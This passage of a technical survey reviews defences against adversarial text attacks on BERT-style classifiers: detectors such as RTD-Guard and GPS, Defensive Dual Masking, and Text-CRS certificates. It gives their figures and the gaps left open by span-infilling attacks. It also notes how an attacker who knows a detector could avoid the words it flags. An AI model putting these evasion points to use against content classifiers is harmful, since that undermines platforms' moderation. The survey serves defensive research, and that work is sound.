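Perplexity-based detection catches few of BAE's adversarial texts, because a masked language model proposes words that read naturally. It would probably do no better against ValCAT, whose edits raise perplexity much less than BERT-Attack's. RTD-Guard, which uses ELECTRA, catches BAE's texts as often as TextFooler's. BAE's replacements are similar to the ones ELECTRA was trained on, since both come from a masked language model.

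RTD-Guard's tests include no span attack. The three replacements in "hoax battalion leiter" are adjacent, but a word-level attack chose them one by one, and they make little sense together. An infilling model generates words that fit together, as in PLAT's "can't recommend Aptopia enough". ELECTRA might flag the invented name, but the words around it form a normal English phrase. PLAT also makes about 16 word edits in an average news item, while RTD-Guard masks only five tokens.

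RTD-Guard processed 2,444 news items in 35.3 seconds, compared with 384.1 seconds for a detector that deletes each word in turn. False alarms would be a bigger problem on a real platform, where most posts are genuine. If one post in 100 were adversarial, RTD-Guard at the setting in the table would catch about 98 of the 100 adversarial posts in every 10,000, but would also flag 990 ordinary ones. Only about 9% of its warnings would be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

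Zhu and colleagues also used adversarial texts generated against an undefended classifier. ELECTRA is publicly available, so an attacker who knew about the detector could run ELECTRA and avoid the words it flags.

### Detectors trained on particular attacks

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) detects adversarial texts by measuring changes in the classifier's internal representation of a text rather than in its prediction. GPS ranks words by the classifier's gradients, masks the top 20 one at a time, and records how far each mask moves the vector that represents the text. These movements were on average 1.89 times as large in attacked texts as in ordinary ones. A small recurrent network, trained on both kinds of text, then uses them to classify the text as adversarial or ordinary.

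The tests used TextFooler, DeepWordBug and a version of BERT-Attack that swaps whole words, but no span attack. Across three datasets and two classifiers, GPS had a detection accuracy of 85.9% to 91.9% against TextFooler and 75.5% to 87.0% against BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack was harder to detect in all six comparisons.

Tuck and Verma also trained the detector on one attack and tested it on another. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of warnings that are correct. A detector trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings scored 0.943 on that attack but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack. In the other five pairings of training and test attack, scores were between 0.839 and 0.915. Similarity between attacks was a poor guide to these scores. A detector trained on TextFooler scored 0.915 on DeepWordBug's misspellings but 0.839 on BERT-Attack, even though BERT-Attack replaces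 words as TextFooler does. The results therefore give little indication of how well such a detector would work on span substitutions.

### Defensive Dual Masking

Detection alone doesn't tell a platform how to label a suspicious text. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*, hide suspicious words and classify what remains:

1. During training, insert masks at the start of every text, equal in number to 20% of its tokens. Train only on these versions.
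2. When a new text arrives, rank its tokens by how rare they are in the training data.
3. Replace the rarest 20% with masks and classify the result, without filling the masks.

The training step inserts masks while keeping all the original words, to teach the classifier to ignore masks. The later step, which masks new texts, removes words. On SST-2's film reviews, accuracy under BERT-Attack was 5.1% without the defence, 33.2% with masks in training alone, 44.7% with masking of new texts alone, and 70.3% with both.

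The table gives a BERT classifier's accuracy without and with the defence:

| Dataset | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.6% → 91.9% | 4.6% → 63.3% | 5.1% → 70.3% |
| AG News | 92.8% → 92.8% | 19.1% → 82.3% | 27.2% → 83.6% |
| IMDB | 91.4% → 91.9% | 10.3% → 76.3% | 5.8% → 79.6% |
| MR | 85.7% → 86.0% | 6.5% → 55.2% | 8.7% → 62.6% |

The defence also worked against TextBugger and DeepWordBug, and against SemAttack, which limits how far its edits may change the meaning. Yang and colleagues compare it with many other defences and report that it had the highest average accuracy under attack on all four datasets. However, they took most of the other defences' figures from the original papers, so the conditions may have differed.

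Most of the words that the defence masks are ones the attack did not change. In an attacked IMDB review, the defence masked about 43 tokens on average, of which BERT-Attack had changed about nine. A long review can lose the other 34 and still be clearly positive or negative. Short texts are more difficult. On MR, the rarity rule missed 28.5% of the tokens that BERT-Attack had changed.

Yang and colleagues also tried MLMD in place of the rarity rule. It found between 80% and 97% of the tokens BERT-Attack had changed, depending on the dataset, so mask-based detection can work against an attack that takes its replacement words from BERT. Accuracy under BERT-Attack rose to 88.5% on IMDB and 68.9% on MR.

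The tests included no span attack, and the rarity rule seems poorly suited to one. Infilling models often produce phrases made of common words, such as "nothing like air", which would rank low on a list of rare tokens. PLAT's edits to a news item cover about a third of its length, so hiding at most 20% of the text could not hide them all.

Counting the original label as correct can also overstate a defence's accuracy, because an attack may change which label is correct. If a defence masked "nothing" where CLARE had changed "do something" to "do nothing", it might restore the old answer, and the experiment would wrongly count this as a success. Defensive Dual Masking averaged 64.0% accuracy across four attacks on MNLI, where edits easily change the correct label, so some of that accuracy may come from ignoring real changes of meaning.

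### What a certificate guarantees

The defences above may fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. A certificate is a proof that no edit within a stated limit, called the radius, can change the classifier's answer for a particular text, whatever method the attacker uses.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, obtain certificates by randomised smoothing. As in the defence of Hauser and colleagues, the defender classifies many randomly altered copies of a text, and here returns the most common class. If that class wins by a wide margin, a small edit cannot change enough of the copies to overturn the result. Text-CRS uses different random changes for each kind of edit:

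| Edit | Random changes to the copies | What the radius limits |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | replace words with synonyms, favouring close ones | the sum of the new words' ranks in lists of synonyms |
| Reordering | shuffle words within groups | the total distance that words move |
| Insertion | shuffle the text and add noise to the word vectors | the distance between the new and old vectors |
| Deletion | shuffle the text and delete words | the number of words deleted |

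For insertion and deletion, the change in word order must also stay within its own limit.

For substitution, let *p*A be a lower bound on the probability of the winning class across the random copies, and *p*B an upper bound for its strongest rival. The radius is

*R* = max { (1/2ε) log(*p*A/*p*B), −(1/ε) log(1 − *p*A + *p*B) },

where ε is 5 divided by the number of synonyms in each list. With 250 synonyms, ε is 0.02. If *p*A is 0.95 and *p*B is 0.05, the two expressions are 73.6 and 115.1, so the radius is about 115. An attacker could replace ten words with their eleventh-closest synonyms, a total of 110, and the answer would provably stay the same.

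The guarantee applies only to words on the lists. The lists come from GloVe word embeddings, so they can miss a replacement that BERT chose for its context. They may also include opposites, in which case the certificate would guarantee the same answer after an edit that should change it.

With BERT on AG News, Text-CRS correctly classified and certified 92.8% of texts for substitution, 95.6% for reordering, 93.6% for insertion and 94.6% for deletion. These figures do not require a large radius, and the share of certified texts falls as the required radius grows, eventually to zero.

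Zhang and colleagues also tested the system on texts that had fooled an undefended classifier. Averaged over datasets and models, it correctly classified and certified 88.0% of TextFooler's texts and 77.1% of those from BAE's insertion mode. Its reported 64% advantage over SAFER, an earlier certified defence, arises mainly because SAFER can certify only substitutions and scores zero on BAE's insertions and the three other attacks, which reordered words, inserted synonyms or deleted words. Against TextFooler, the lead over SAFER was 1.5 percentage points.

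Certification requires a lot of computation, with about 100,000 predictions for each text in the main tests. The result holds with 99.9% confidence. For insertion and deletion, the method also shuffles the entire text, so the classifier can make little use of word order. This had a limited effect on performance for news topics and reviews, but it would seriously reduce performance on a task such as MNLI, where word order can determine the answer.

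None of the tests included a span attack. In principle, the insertion certificate covers any combination of the four edits within its limits. This includes replacing "awesome" with "pretty good", which is a substitution plus an insertion. But those limits are tight. With a radius of 2, the BERT version could withstand about 53% of random insertions drawn from the five closest words in the embedding, and about 11% of those drawn from the closest 50. A longer phrase would use up the radius faster, and an infilling model does not select words by their closeness in the embedding.
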